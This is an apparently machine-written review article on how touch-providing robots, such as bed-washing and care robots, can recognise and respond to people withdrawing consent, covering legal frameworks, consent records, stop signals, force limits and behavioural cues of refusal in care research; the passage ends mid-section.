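# Detecting and honouring withdrawn consent during physical contact with robots

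## What it means to withdraw consent to a robot's touch

Some robots have to touch people to do their work. A person withdraws consent when they decide that contact they had accepted should end. They may say so, show it without words, or keep it to themselves. Getting a robot to recognise the decision and act on it is a problem for robotics and machine safety, though the idea of consent comes mostly from law and medicine.

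*RABBIT* (2024) describes a robot that soaps and washes people in bed at a preset speed and force. Participants rated their comfort at 4.83 on average, against a notional 5 for an expert human carer, and everyone who had felt neutral or uneasy beforehand about a robot touching them later reported feeling comfortable. But a woman might agree to such a wash, be content for ten minutes, then stiffen and turn her face to the wall as the pad moves up towards her neck. She says nothing, and the pressure on her skin is no greater than before. She may be cold or ticklish, or she may want the robot to leave her alone. A human carer would probably pause and ask. A buyer cannot learn from a good comfort rating what the robot would do, because people who stay content never test its response.

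Robots touch people in care and in other settings. Factory workers share space with robot arms. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the international standard for industrial robots, calls this a collaborative task. Contact there is often an unplanned bump or brush. *PrioriTouch* (2025) deals with robots that help people stand, bathe and dress. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance by a Humanoid Robot* (2026), the robot guides older adults by touch as they walk. Other robots massage backs, hold an ultrasound probe against the skin, or give hugs.

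It matters who starts the contact. *Mirror Skin* (2025), which describes a robot skin that displays an intended touch before it happens, lists reasons people touch robots, including to express emotion, guide the machine and give it instructions. Someone who touches a robot with their hand can usually end the contact by lifting their hand off. When the robot starts the contact, known as robot-initiated touch, it controls the path, the force and the moment of release, and the person may be lying down or half dressed. A hug is in between, since the person walks into it and the robot's arms then close. The purpose of the touch also matters. In nursing research reviewed in *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (2022), Chen and colleagues found that people responded more favourably to a robot cleaning their skin than to one touching them for comfort.

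### Permission with limits

Consent to contact is permission for a particular touch, within limits, and the person who gives it can withdraw it at any time. English law on medical and personal care already uses a very similar idea. The Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009) applies it to everything from major surgery to help with dressing. Touching a patient without valid consent may be battery, a civil or criminal wrong, and a patient with the capacity to decide may withdraw consent during a procedure.

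The limits can be quite fine. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of supernumerary robotic limbs, which act as extra arms close to the body, found that participants set different rules for different regions. They would let the robotic hand act largely by itself, but near sensitive areas they wanted to control the limb manually or confirm what it did. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, writes permission of this kind as a record that software could check:

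C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

Here H is the person, A the set of actions they allow, S the places where they allow them (rooms, or regions of the body), T the start and end times, and E the actions they have ruled out. P is 1 if the robot may pass the permission on to another robot and 0 if it may not. Haklidir is writing about teams of robots, but the record also works for a single robot, and it shows that withdrawal can be partial. The woman in bed may want the whole wash to end, which closes the time window T, or she may want the robot to leave her neck alone but wash her legs, which only adds an entry to E. Haklidir concedes that the framework does not yet model withdrawal, so it has no way to update the record when she turns away.

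Contact can be safe without being consented to. Engineers can make contact acceptably safe through power and force limiting, which caps the force and pressure a robot can apply to each part of the body. The pad presses no harder after the woman turns away, so a robot can stay under every cap and still be touching someone who does not want it. Haklidir draws the same distinction in European law, where the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of sharing a space with robots but does not require a robot to check that anyone has agreed to what it is doing. Safety does govern how the contact ends. Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent* advises clinicians to stop as soon as it is safe once a patient signals that they want to stop, and a robot that has lifted someone halfway out of a chair cannot simply let go.

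Wanting the contact to end, showing it, and the robot recognising it are separate events, and one can easily happen without the others. The woman may want the wash to end but lie still, out of politeness or because she doubts that the machine would respond. She may stiffen only because the soap is cold. She may say "stop" when running water is too loud for the microphone to pick up her voice. Human carers misread people too. The Department of Health warns that an apparent objection may be a cry of pain, and that reassurance may be enough for the patient to agree to go on. It still advises stopping, if at all possible, and finding out what the patient means.

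A robot can observe only a person's behaviour, so engineers need a term, "dissent", for anything a person does that shows they do not want the contact. The term also covers people who cannot give legal consent. Medical Protection asks clinicians to stop a procedure when such patients, in pain or discomfort, indicate that they want it to stop.

A written promise that participants can withdraw from a study does not enable a robot to recognise when they no longer want its touch. The older adults in the walking study knew that they could withdraw at any time, as research participants normally do. The researchers could keep that promise by ending the session, even if the humanoid did not notice that somebody wanted it to let go.

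### The case for studying consent

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, argued that human–robot interaction research should study consent as a subject in its own right. Earlier researchers had mostly measured preferences, finding, for example, that people generally like a robot to approach from the front and dislike one that comes from behind. But a general preference about angles of approach cannot explain why someone about to be hit by a car would accept a shove from behind. Sarathy and colleagues explain this by consent, since the person would have agreed if there had been time to ask.

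The framework comes from the law of intentional torts, civil wrongs such as battery. Actual consent is a state of mind, a willingness to let the act happen, and words and gestures are only evidence of it. Apparent consent exists where someone reasonably but wrongly believes that the other person is willing, as when a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure without knowing that the patient hates physical contact. Presumed consent covers the shove. Constructive consent permits some minor acts even when the person openly objects, such as a police officer's order to wait in the car at the scene of an accident.

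Sarathy and colleagues add reluctant consent to these, and the law gives less help with it. In their example, a taxi passenger sits in silence while the driver goes through a part of town that the passenger associates with past trauma. The passenger may look away from the windows or close their eyes. The driver might have a legal defence, since nobody objected, but Sarathy and colleagues think the driver should notice the reluctance and look for another route. The woman facing the wall is in much the same position, and a designer who considered only what would hold up in court would let the robot carry on washing her.

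Sarathy and colleagues also distinguish between cues that grant consent, deny it, withhold it for now ("not yet"), attach a condition to it, or revoke it. A "no" is a revocation only if the person has already agreed, and otherwise it is a denial, so a robot cannot interpret the word without some record of what came before. They conclude that, because consent can lapse during any behaviour, even an automatic one such as approaching or making eye contact, the robot's software needs a built-in way to interrupt, suppress or alter that behaviour when consent changes. On their account, consent often lasts as long as the interaction does and is more than a condition to satisfy at the start.

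This research programme has no experiments behind it, and it leaves open whether a robot should act on a cue at once or ask for confirmation first, which engineers would need to know. Some of the legal categories are also poorly suited to robots. Presumed and constructive consent help a court decide whether to excuse someone after the fact, but in the control software of a washing robot they would allow the robot to continue. Sarathy and colleagues call both categories controversial.

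### Lintvedt's objection

Mona Naomi Lintvedt, who researched the legal side of human–robot interaction at the University of Oslo, thinks roboticists use the word "consent" too freely. In *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, a talk to lawyers in Copenhagen, Lintvedt (2022) asked "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" and quoted the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's warning against "lazy or casual appeals to consent". The slides also cited a news report from Moscow that July about a chess-playing robot that grabbed and broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent, who had presumably agreed to play chess but not to be grabbed.

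In the book chapter *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), Lintvedt writes that robotics researchers use "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and emphasise personal information, although a robot with a body also intrudes on physical privacy. A person who ticks a box to allow camera recordings has not agreed to be touched, and can push the robot's arm away without asking for the recordings to be deleted.

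There is good support for the charge that work on robots treats consent mainly as a matter of data. The *Privacy* page of the HRI Value Compass, a current design tool for robot makers, places consent under privacy and ties it closely to control over data flows. A Delft thesis, *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, found that robot ethics generally treats privacy as a matter of who gets which information. Rosén and Geiskkovitch (2025), in *Reimagining Informed Consent in Human-Robot Interaction*, report criticism that current consent practice overlooks what is distinctive about interacting with a machine that has a body. Part of the reason may be that data law offers a model that is easier to adopt. Haklidir judges the EU's data protection regulation to be the most developed legal model of consent, with an explicit right to withdraw, but its drafters had data processing in mind.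 A company can take some time to stop processing a file, whereas a robot with its hand on someone's neck needs to respond more urgently. Medical law separates consent to touch from consent to data use, and the Department of Health's guide to bodily contact expressly excludes the use of personal information.

Lintvedt also claims, more radically, that valid consent to an AI-driven robot may be impossible, because people cannot easily understand what the machine can do or will do, and in many cases can only answer yes or no. Berzuk (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, questions whether information can prepare people for the social instincts that robots trigger when they smile or hesitate. Touch itself may also influence people. Ellwood (2021), in *A pat on the hand from a humanoid robot boosts positive feelings*, reports an experiment in which students were more likely to comply with a robot's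 request if the robot patted their hand. A yes given while a robot is touching someone is therefore weaker evidence that they are willing.

All this is a much stronger objection to relying on a person's agreement than to acting on their wish to stop. The woman in bed does not need to understand the robot's software to know that she wants the pad off her neck. A simple "no" is enough to end a wash, even though a one-word answer would not be enough to establish informed agreement. If her agreement was poorly informed, her power to end the contact matters more, since it is most of the control she has left.

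Legally, withdrawing consent requires capacity, so the Department of Health asks practitioners to try to establish whether a distressed patient still has it. If the patient does not, they may sometimes continue in the patient's best interests, but they must never use this as an excuse to ignore distress. Few people would trust a robot to assess capacity, and a wash can nearly always wait, so the sensible default for a washing robot is to stop and call someone.

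The complaint about data hardly applies to Sarathy and colleagues' legal framework, which rests on battery and so concerns bodies from the start. It does apply to their discussion of robot vacuum cleaners, which treats getting in people's way and recording video in private rooms as if they raised the same question. Nor can they answer Lintvedt's doubt about the original consent, since a robot that stops reliably may still have been touching someone who never properly agreed.

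### Errors and stops

Somabotics' *Workshop on Methodological Innovation in Robot Touch at HRI 2026* (2026) reported that the field still lacks a shared vocabulary for touch that technology initiates. A few terms need defining before anyone can compare robots.

A missed withdrawal occurs when the robot continues contact that the person wanted to end, as when the woman has had enough and the pad keeps moving. A false stop occurs when the robot ends contact that the person still wanted, as when she only turns to look at the clock and the arm retreats. The missed withdrawal is usually worse, because the robot is then touching someone against their will. But false stops leave people wet and half washed, and a robot that keeps breaking off to ask may wear them down. Haklidir warns that too many requests for renewed consent lead to rubber-stamping, which would make the answers unreliable. Because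 both errors depend on what the person wanted, a tester cannot count either from the robot's logs.

Response time runs from the person's first signal to the end of the unwanted force or contact. Suppose the woman stiffens, the robot detects this after 0.8 seconds, its motors stop at 1.1 seconds, and the pad leaves her skin at 3 seconds. The response time is 3 seconds. A manufacturer who timed only the interval from detection to standstill would report 0.3 seconds.

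Machine safety already has two kinds of stop. One is the protective stop, which the robot's safety system triggers automatically, for instance when a person comes too close, and after which operation can resume under set conditions. The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, cites ISO's definition of it as a stop that halts motion for safeguarding and retains the programme logic to make a restart easier. Retaining the logic is convenient on a production line, but at a bedside it could mean that the pad continues from where it stopped.

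A person triggers an emergency stop with a dedicated control, typically a red button, and someone must deliberately reset it. It helps only a person who can reach the button and thinks the situation is serious enough to press it. The ISO standard for emergency stops, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015), applies to most machines but does not cover functions such as reversing a movement. An arm can therefore perform an emergency stop correctly with its pad still against the woman's neck, and the response time continues until something moves the pad away.

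## Agreeing the terms before contact begins

If a robot is washing a woman in bed and she says "no", she may mean to end the whole wash, rule out one part of her body or refuse something new. The robot should lift the pad in each case, and a plain "stop" should work without any record of the terms she accepted. But the robot needs that record to know whether it may carry on with her legs.

For a wash, the record that Haklidir proposes leaves out the purpose of the touch, the force, the stop signal and the people who may use it. A fuller record might look like this:

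| Term | Entry for this morning's wash |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Washing only, no comforting touch |
| Regions | Arms, lower legs and upper back; neck only if she says yes at the time |
| Exclusions | Face, breasts, buttocks and genitals, which a human carer will wash |
| Force | The robot's preset limit for each region, lighter on the shins |
| Duration | 10:00 to 10:20 |
| Stop signal | "Stop", or two taps on the bed rail with either hand |
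| Who may stop the robot | She, her daughter or any carer, without giving a reason |
| Who may add to the terms | Only she |
| Other robots | None |

Suppose the pad reaches her neck at 10:09. If the robot has not asked, it has broken the terms, whatever she does next. If it asks and she says "no", she has denied permission for her neck, and the rest of the record still applies. If she says "yes" and then "no" a few seconds later, she has withdrawn consent for her neck, and the robot should find out whether she also wants the wash to end. If the pad stops washing and begins to stroke her hand, the region and force are within the terms but the purpose is not. The permission expires at 10:20, even if nobody has said anything.

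Several people can narrow the agreed terms, but only the person being touched can widen them. If a robot is washing a woman, her daughter may stop the wash, even though this is a nuisance if the woman is enjoying it. Her daughter may not add the neck to the list of places the robot can touch. If the woman wants to stop early, a record that she agreed to twenty minutes is no reason to continue.

### Turning preferences into force limits

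Force is the hardest entry to fill in, because few people know how many newtons they would accept on their abdomen. For *PrioriTouch*, researchers at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute rested a robot arm on 11 volunteers and had them give feedback in words or in newtons, and ten of them preferred words.

The researchers took their starting limits from a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. Respondents looked at a sketch of a soft, human-shaped home robot and marked on a body map of 37 regions where they would be comfortable with its touch. They did this for functional assistance, emergencies and sympathy. Arms and hands drew the most selections, 779 across the three categories. People tended to choose the back for heavier support. Very few chose the buttocks or genitals, although these areas still need to be washed.

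The counts gave a ranking of regions by how open people were to touch there. A robot reaching across a bed may press on the stomach and the shoulder at once, and easing one can load the other, so the ranking tells it which to relieve first. The counts also set a force limit for each region b:

f_max(b) = 0.7 × f_pain(b) × S(b)

Here f_pain(b) is a published estimate of the force at which region b starts to hurt, and S(b) is the number of times people chose that region divided by the number for the most popular one. The most popular region therefore gets 70% of its pain limit, and a region chosen half as often gets 35% of its own.

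This is a convenient starting point, but S counts how many people would accept a touch, and the formula uses it to set how hard the touch may be. Suppose half as many people accept a touch on the thigh as on the arm. The robot then touches everyone fairly gently on the thigh, including people who didn't want to be touched there at all. Their refusal belongs among the exclusions, since no force would be light enough for them.

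The researchers recognise that comfort during contact can differ from what people say in advance, so the robot adjusts as it goes. If someone says "my stomach hurts a bit", it lowers the limit for the abdomen, moves the arm away, tests new priorities in a simulation and resumes work. The simulation took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved. But the software sorts feedback into only four kinds, a large or small decrease in force and a large or small increase. None of them means "stop", so it would treat someone who wanted the contact to end as someone who wanted less pressure. The published procedure also has no step in which the robot asks before resuming.

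Eight people without visible mobility limitations then tried the system in bed, while the robot wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs. Seven preferred it to a simpler controller that reordered its priorities whenever a force exceeded its limit. Its ratings out of 5 were higher for comfort (4.82 against 4.65), safety (4.65 against 4.59) and cleaning (3.06 against 2.53), but the differences in comfort and safety were small compared with the variation between participants. Both controllers started from the survey's ranking, so the comparison did not test the ranking itself. The researchers also told participants to keep still, so the study did not test what the robot would do if a person pulled away.

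### Announcing the touch

Chen and colleagues' experiment with a robot nurse shows why the record should state the purpose of contact separately. Each of 56 students lay on a bed in a mock hospital room while the robot wiped their forearm with a towel-covered hand. The wiping was the same for everyone, lasting about seven seconds at an average of 2.4 newtons. Nobody had told the students that the robot would touch them. The robot told half of them that it was cleaning their arm, and the other half that everything would be all right. Within each half, it spoke to 14 people before the touch and to 14 after it.

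Of the 28 people who heard the comforting words, 10 agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with 1 of the 28 in the cleaning group. On a seven-point scale, the cleaning group rated the touch's necessity at 4.8 and the comfort group at 2.9. Yet all 56 lay down and let the robot touch them again, including the 11 who would have preferred it not to, so their cooperation was poor evidence that they wanted the touch.

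Surprisingly, people who heard the robot speak before it touched them reported more arousal, less positive feeling and a stronger preference not to be touched, although only the difference in arousal remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Skin-conductance readings from 40 participants showed that arousal rose at the first thing the robot did after a long silence, whether that was speaking or moving its arm, so the reach itself may have served as a warning. Three people who had heard the robot speak first said that its voice startled them. The comforting sentence did not mention touch, so half of the "warned" group had not really been warned. Fifteen participants asked for some warning in future, 11 of whom had not received one.

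Robots should still warn people before touching them. *Improving Clinical Practice*, a review for dentists whose patients have a history of sexual violence, recommends asking permission before each step of treatment and quotes the slogan "inform before you perform". It reports that explanations beforehand reduced patients' distress and fear. The findings are compatible if the effect of a warning depends on its timing and manner. A carer or the robot can explain the touch in ordinary conversation while agreeing the terms, and the robot can then approach slowly and in plain view. A hugging robot can avoid part of the problem by waiting for the person to come to it.

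People who can see a robot reaching towards them still have to guess where its hand will land. *Mirror Skin* addresses this with a display on the robot's surface that shows a live image of the body part it is about to touch, with a small portrait of whoever should start the contact. Twelve people tried it in virtual reality, working out from each cue who would touch whom and where. With only the robot's gestures and gaze, they were right 82% of the time and took 5.1 seconds on average. They were right 97% of the time and took 2.3 seconds with the display alone, and 94% and 2.9 seconds when the robot also moved.

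A person can object in advance only to a touch they have understood. Chen and colleagues' robot took about seven seconds to reach the forearm, so someone who needed five seconds to work out its target would have about two left to refuse. The robots and settings differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a robot should announce its target before it starts to move.

The experiment covered only touches to and from the arms, the robot always stopped short of contact, and it did not compare the display with speech. A display is also useless to someone who cannot see it. A woman facing the wall, for example, would miss the display but would hear speech if the water were not running.

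### A stop signal that the person can make

An announcement does little for a person who cannot answer it. Dentists have the same problem, since their patients can hardly talk during treatment. In *‘Message to Dentist’*, a study of anxious children, every child agreed a stop signal with the dental team and signed a form to confirm it. Most chose to raise a hand, but some preferred to click their fingers or shake their feet. A dentist in *Your Teeth, You Are in Control* thought signing made the promise more official, so children could trust it.

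Disabled adults differ even more in the signals they can make or would want to use. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026), six people who need help with eating imagined a robot assisting them in a restaurant. A woman with quadriplegia wanted to control it by voice and rejected all eleven other methods on the researchers' list. A woman with spinal muscular atrophy rejected voice but would use a finger pad, eye gaze, head movements or a mouth-operated joystick. A third participant could press buttons on a good day but expected to need more help when her hand was sore. A fourth worried that the robot would confuse her voice with other people's in a noisy room, and wanted a red, yellow and green light to show what it was about to do.

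Kashyap and colleagues recorded people's preferences but did not test a stop signal. Still, no single control would have suited all six people, so a manufacturer that supplies only a red button or only a microphone limits who can stop its robot. A person's preferred method may also fail during the task. The woman who wanted only voice control could not easily say "stop" with a fork in her mouth, so she would need a second signal, even if she likes it less.

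The signal for withdrawing consent should not depend on a limb that the robot is holding, so the bed-bath record allows taps with either hand. The person should try the signal before contact begins and see the robot respond. They should try it again if they tire or change position.

Someone who cannot speak may still be able to signal deliberately, such as by blinking or moving a foot. If they have no reliable signal, people who know them can write down what the person usually does when unhappy, and a carer should stay in the room. One of the diners similarly suggested that an aide could correct the robot, because the aide knows the person's history and wants.

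### When someone else gives permission

Some people cannot legally agree to the terms themselves. Research ethics has a fairly settled procedure in which a representative, such as a relative or guardian, consents for them and the researcher also seeks their own "assent". *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* defines assent as an affirmative agreement from someone who understands at least a little of what will happen and can communicate a choice. Assent alone is not enough to enrol anyone. The representative's consent is not always enough either, because according to *A Tale of Two Capacities*, researchers should respect dissent from children and from adults who lack capacity, including dissent expressed as verbal or physical distress.

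In *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, a Swedish study of how carers help people with dementia to move, the researchers asked for assent close to each filmed transfer and accepted a non-verbal sign of willingness to cooperate. They would not include anyone who seemed displeased or whose wishes they could not make out. A robot could likewise ask before each wash, even if a relative has approved a month of them.

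Consent is harder to handle in care than in research, because a person may lose a lot by refusing every wash but loses little by leaving a study. People with advanced dementia may refuse by stiffening, gripping onto things or hitting out. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* notes that some researchers regard such acts as meaningful communication about the care. The person may be objecting to how the care is given, since *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* lists carers who do not listen among the causes of refusal.

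The argument for letting the representative's permission prevail is that the person may not understand what will happen without the care. *Medical procedures in children using a conceptual framework* describes adults making this argument when they hold a child down for a blood test or eye drops, and criticises clinicians for relying on holding too much and seldom questioning it. Nurses in *Autonomy conquers all*, who visit people with dementia at home, generally opposed force because they judged that it would do more damage than missed care, partly because the person might not let them in again. However, the same study found grey areas of coercion as well as reduced care, and *Trust-building interventions to home-dwelling persons with dementia who resist care* cites a Belgian study in which home-care nurses reported a 52% rate of involuntary treatment among such patients.

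A robot should not use force to settle this argument. *Clinical Holding in Pediatric Venipuncture* treats restraint as a last resort, to be used as briefly and with as little force as possible. Nurses in *Children's rights as law in Sweden* described holding a child's arm while distracting the child, and stopping if that did not work. They could also postpone less urgent procedures. These decisions require judgement about how necessary the care is and when to give up, and someone has to answer for the result. A representative should therefore be able to approve what the robot may attempt, but not switch off its response to dissent. If the care cannot wait, a human carer should take over.

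Care homes may buy washing robots because they are short of staff, but if a person resists most washes, the work will go back to the staff. A washing robot is probably unsuitable for that person.

### Whether people can agree to a robot's terms

Berzuk's objection to relying on informed consent applies to people with full capacity too. Informed consent requires "congruence", a match between what the user believes about the robot and what it is and can do. It also requires autonomy, the freedom to decide without undue pressure. Social robots undermine both by imitating feelings and attention that they do not have. In one experiment that Berzuk describes, participants were told they could quit a tedious task whenever they liked. When they tried to quit, a robot urged them to go on, and almost half obeyed, many after repeated protests. Some said they obeyed because the robot could not respond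 to anything unexpected.

That is a strong argument against letting a robot negotiate once somebody has asked it to stop, since even "just one more minute" could easily lead them to comply after withdrawing consent. It is also a reason to settle the terms before the robot touches anyone, preferably with a human carer asking the questions.

Congruence also matters in practice, because a robot with a kind face and a soft voice gives the impression that it will notice discomfort. If it cannot detect stiffening, the woman may lie there waiting for it to notice. Whoever explains the terms should therefore tell her which signals the robot can detect and which it will miss, since this bears directly on her decision to consent. Berzuk accepts that some mismatch is unavoidable in a social robot and advises designers to confine it to matters that have little bearing on that decision.

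Explanation will not help everyone. Berzuk discusses a small humanoid robot for children with autism, where the parents may understand an explanation of how it works but the child may not. A practised stop signal would probably protect the child better. The objection also applies more strongly to broad consent, such as agreeing to "care", than to specific consent, such as agreeing to have one's arms washed for ten minutes.

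### Permission passed between machines

Broad permission causes more trouble when several robots share the work. In an example from Haklidir, a patient agrees that a nurse robot may help with "daily care assistance". The nurse robot delegates delivering a drug to a pharmacy robot, which delegates administering it to a bedside robot. Hours may have passed by then, and the bedside robot has no access to the conversation in which the patient agreed or to any preferences the patient expressed.

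Haklidir proposes a score, Γ, for deciding when a robot should ask again:

Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × time elapsed + 0.2 × length of the chain + 0.2 × vagueness

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Haklidir gives the drug 0.6 for irreversibility. Three hours out of a permitted eight gives 0.375, a chain length of three out of a maximum of five gives 0.6, and the vagueness of "daily care" counts as 0.3. The weighted total is 0.495, which is above the chosen threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can do it without asking. The weights are illustrative, and with a threshold of 0.5 the robot could have gone ahead with the drug without asking.

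The score may hardly matter for a bed bath, because Haklidir classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible and requires fresh consent from the person for any irreversible action, whatever the score. A second robot that arrived to rinse the woman's back would have to ask her, even if the first robot already had her permission.

A second measure, "scope creep", is the share of a robot's permissions that fall outside the original consent. This score can be misleadingly low. Suppose the rinsing robot receives eight permissions, of which seven match what she agreed to and the eighth lets it touch her neck. The score is only 1 − 7/8, or 0.125, even though her neck is where she was most likely to object. A robot that touches people should refuse any permission missing from the original record. Haklidir's default is safer still, since no robot may pass consent on unless the person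 has said it may.

When several robots are helping the same person, a withdrawal of consent must reach all of them. One robot might support a woman while she sits forward and another washes her back. If she says "stop" and only the washing robot detects it, the signal must also reach the supporting robot, which must not drop her. Haklidir regards sending such a signal through several robots in real time as an unsolved engineering problem.

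## How people show that they want contact to stop

Even if a woman can end a robot's wash by tapping on the bed rail, she may push the pad away instead, turn her head, or lie still and wait for the robot to finish. Most research on how people behave at such moments is about people being touched by other people, mainly in dementia care and dentistry. The evidence from robots is less direct because it comes from people who touched a virtual robot, danced with robot arms or took orders from a robot that never touched them. None of them was trying to get away from a machine that was washing or dressing them.

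### What people do, and what else it could mean

In dementia care research, *Nurturing Attentiveness* (Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) used a scale that counts 13 ways of refusing care: turning away, pulling away, pushing away, pushing and pulling, grabbing an object, grabbing a person, pressing the limbs together, hitting or kicking, saying no, crying, threatening, screaming and clenching the mouth. The scale does not include letting go, flinching, stiffening or falling silent. Nearly all these behaviours can also occur for reasons other than wanting contact to stop.

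Words are usually the clearest signal, but a person who says "no" may be answering a carer who asked if the water was too hot. People with dementia may also say "no" because they did not understand the question, as *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* points out. Cries are less clear than words, because a person may yelp at cold soap and still be happy to continue.

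People sometimes push only after saying something hasn't worked. In *Acceptability of non-speculum clinician sampling for cervical screening in older women*, a woman recalls telling the man examining her that it hurt. He carried on, and she went to push his hand away. A robot that responded only to pushes would have missed her first signal. But pushing or leaning away doesn't always mean that someone wants contact to stop. They may be steadying themselves, sitting up or reaching for a glass of water.

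People may show that they want contact to stop by letting go, such as by dropping a flannel or loosening their arms in a hug, but they may also let go because their hand is tired. Pulling back a limb is easier to notice than letting go. *Description of Process and Content of Online Dementia Coaching for Family Caregivers* reports that some people press their limbs together so that nobody can wash an armpit or the groin. These movements may also be caused by a cramp, and a person may pull back one arm to help by offering the other.

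A flinch may show only surprise, and someone who jumps when a robot arm appears beside them may still want to be washed. In the experiment for *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), a robot arm moved towards people at up to a metre per second while they answered a quiz on a tablet, and stopped within 25 centimetres of them. The researchers were studying involuntary movements, which they treat as a hazard the robot should avoid causing.

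People stiffen when they refuse care, but also when they are cold, when they are bracing to be lifted, or when a condition such as spasticity tightens their muscles. They may turn their faces away because a touch is unwelcome, or because they want to see a visitor at the door. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), one participant was unsure whether looking at a different object cancelled the robot's task, so a person may worry that an idle glance will count as a command.

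Silence is the most ambiguous sign, since a contented person may doze off. In *Dental professional recognition of dental anxiety from a patient perspective*, Höglund, Wårdh and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Swedish adults who were afraid of the dentist. Some went quiet in the chair, while others could not stop talking. Some held their breath, moved their limbs or made noises without meaning to. Others wriggled or cleared their throats on purpose to distract themselves. Their wriggling was a sign of distress, but they did it to get through the treatment.

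### Resistance to care in dementia

People with advanced dementia often cannot explain what is wrong, so carers depend heavily on observing their behaviour. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues filmed 26 episodes of care, such as tooth cleaning and hair washing, involving 14 people with advanced dementia and 12 carers. They found refusals in 32% of the five-minute sections of film. The most common form was pushing away in family homes and saying "no" in care homes. In *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021) recorded refusals in 48.9% of 88 encounters between patients and nursing staff in an American hospital.

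Refusal is therefore common, though the two percentages measure different things. People may refuse bathing more often than they refused the filmed activities, because the researchers filmed only people who were at least partly dressed, and the carers chose activities they thought nobody would mind having recorded.

In one of the films, a daughter trying to clean her mother's teeth gets mixed signals. The mother tells her to be quick and briefly opens her mouth, which looks like agreement. But she also lets go of the toothbrush twice and says twice that she doesn't want to. When her daughter starts brushing anyway, the mother shouts at her not to, and after two minutes she walks out. The researchers thought the daughter's persistence might itself have caused the mixed signals. A robot that took the open mouth as consent and ignored the other signals would make the same mistake, and someone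 lying in bed may not be able to leave.

Even people watching a recording can find it hard to judge how intense a refusal is. Two researchers separately scored the first five minutes of every film. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.905 for how long refusals lasted but only 0.728 for how intense they were. An engineer who wanted a robot to stop only for "strong" refusals would have trouble defining "strong".

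Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2022), in *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance*, asked carers about refusals in the previous month, and 88 of 129 reported at least one kind. The researchers had expected fewer refusals with professional carers or trained carers but found no evidence for either effect. A score ten points higher on an agitation scale was associated with about one more kind of refusal, out of 13, as was a score ten points lower on a scale of independence in everyday tasks. The study cannot establish causes, but the people who need the most help, and whom a washing robot would presumably serve, tend to refuse in more ways.

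People can refuse care for reasons that a carer could put right. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* lists pain, hunger, thirst, not recognising the carer and carers who act too quickly. Someone who resists may object to all contact, or only to being touched by a stranger while hungry. Resistance is still a decision to respect when it has a treatable cause. A person who clenches their mouth because they are in pain does not want the toothbrush, and the cause matters mainly for what the carer does next. *Barriers and Facilitators for Caregivers Providing Involuntary Oral Care* counts any care given while a person with dementia resists as involuntary care. By that definition, a robot that kept washing a person with dementia who was pushing it away would be giving involuntary care.

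### Touching a robot to make it stop

Crowder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human–Robot Interaction*, studied what people do with their hands when they want a robot to behave differently. Twelve people aged 19 to 67 put on a virtual-reality headset and gloves that vibrated when they touched the robot. They found themselves in a living room with Reachy, a humanoid robot, and went through five scenarios three times each:

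- getting its attention while it faced away
- stopping or diverting it before it ran over a puzzle on the floor
- moving it out of their way
- correcting it when it was putting a blue ball on a red mat
- thanking it for baking a cake

The participants could use any gesture they liked. In the puzzle and ball scenarios, the moving part of the robot stopped as soon as a participant touched it. Each trial ended after one gesture, which the researchers treated as complete when the participant had not touched the robot for two seconds.

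The researchers identified nine gestures. Pushes and taps each appeared in four of the five scenarios, so neither had a single meaning. People touched the shoulders, upper torso and gripper most. They touched the shoulders more than any other area both when they wanted the robot's attention and when they wanted it out of the way, so a tap there could mean either. The overall pattern of contact differed significantly between every pair of scenarios, so location helps a little in interpreting a touch. When people thanked the robot, they touched its head, shoulders, hands and back, and some of these touches were playful hits, so a hit is not always an objection.

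For a washing robot, this suggests that a person may try to stop it by touching a part far from the pad. If the robot can detect contact only at the end of its arm, it will miss a push on its shoulder.

In a second experiment, 18 people watched videos of eight gestures and copied them on the robot's arm and torso, producing 5,520 recorded trials. These recordings are useful for training software to distinguish a tap from a grab. They are less useful for detecting withdrawn consent, because people who copy a push from a video aren't trying to get away from the robot.

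The first experiment is closer to the real situation, but the researchers had told everyone to use touch, so it cannot show how many people would have said "stop" or stepped back instead. Each trial also ended after one gesture, so the experiment does not show what people do when a robot ignores them. Crowder and colleagues recorded where the hands met the robot but not how hard they pressed, so their data cannot distinguish a gentle nudge from a shove in the same place. The robot never touched anyone, and the participants were free to move around, whereas a person in a bath may have one arm under water and the other in the robot's grip.

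### Unspoken cues between people

In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) worked with professional dancers, some wearing prostheses, who improvised with a pair of robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and the second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Colleagues sat nearby with emergency stop buttons.

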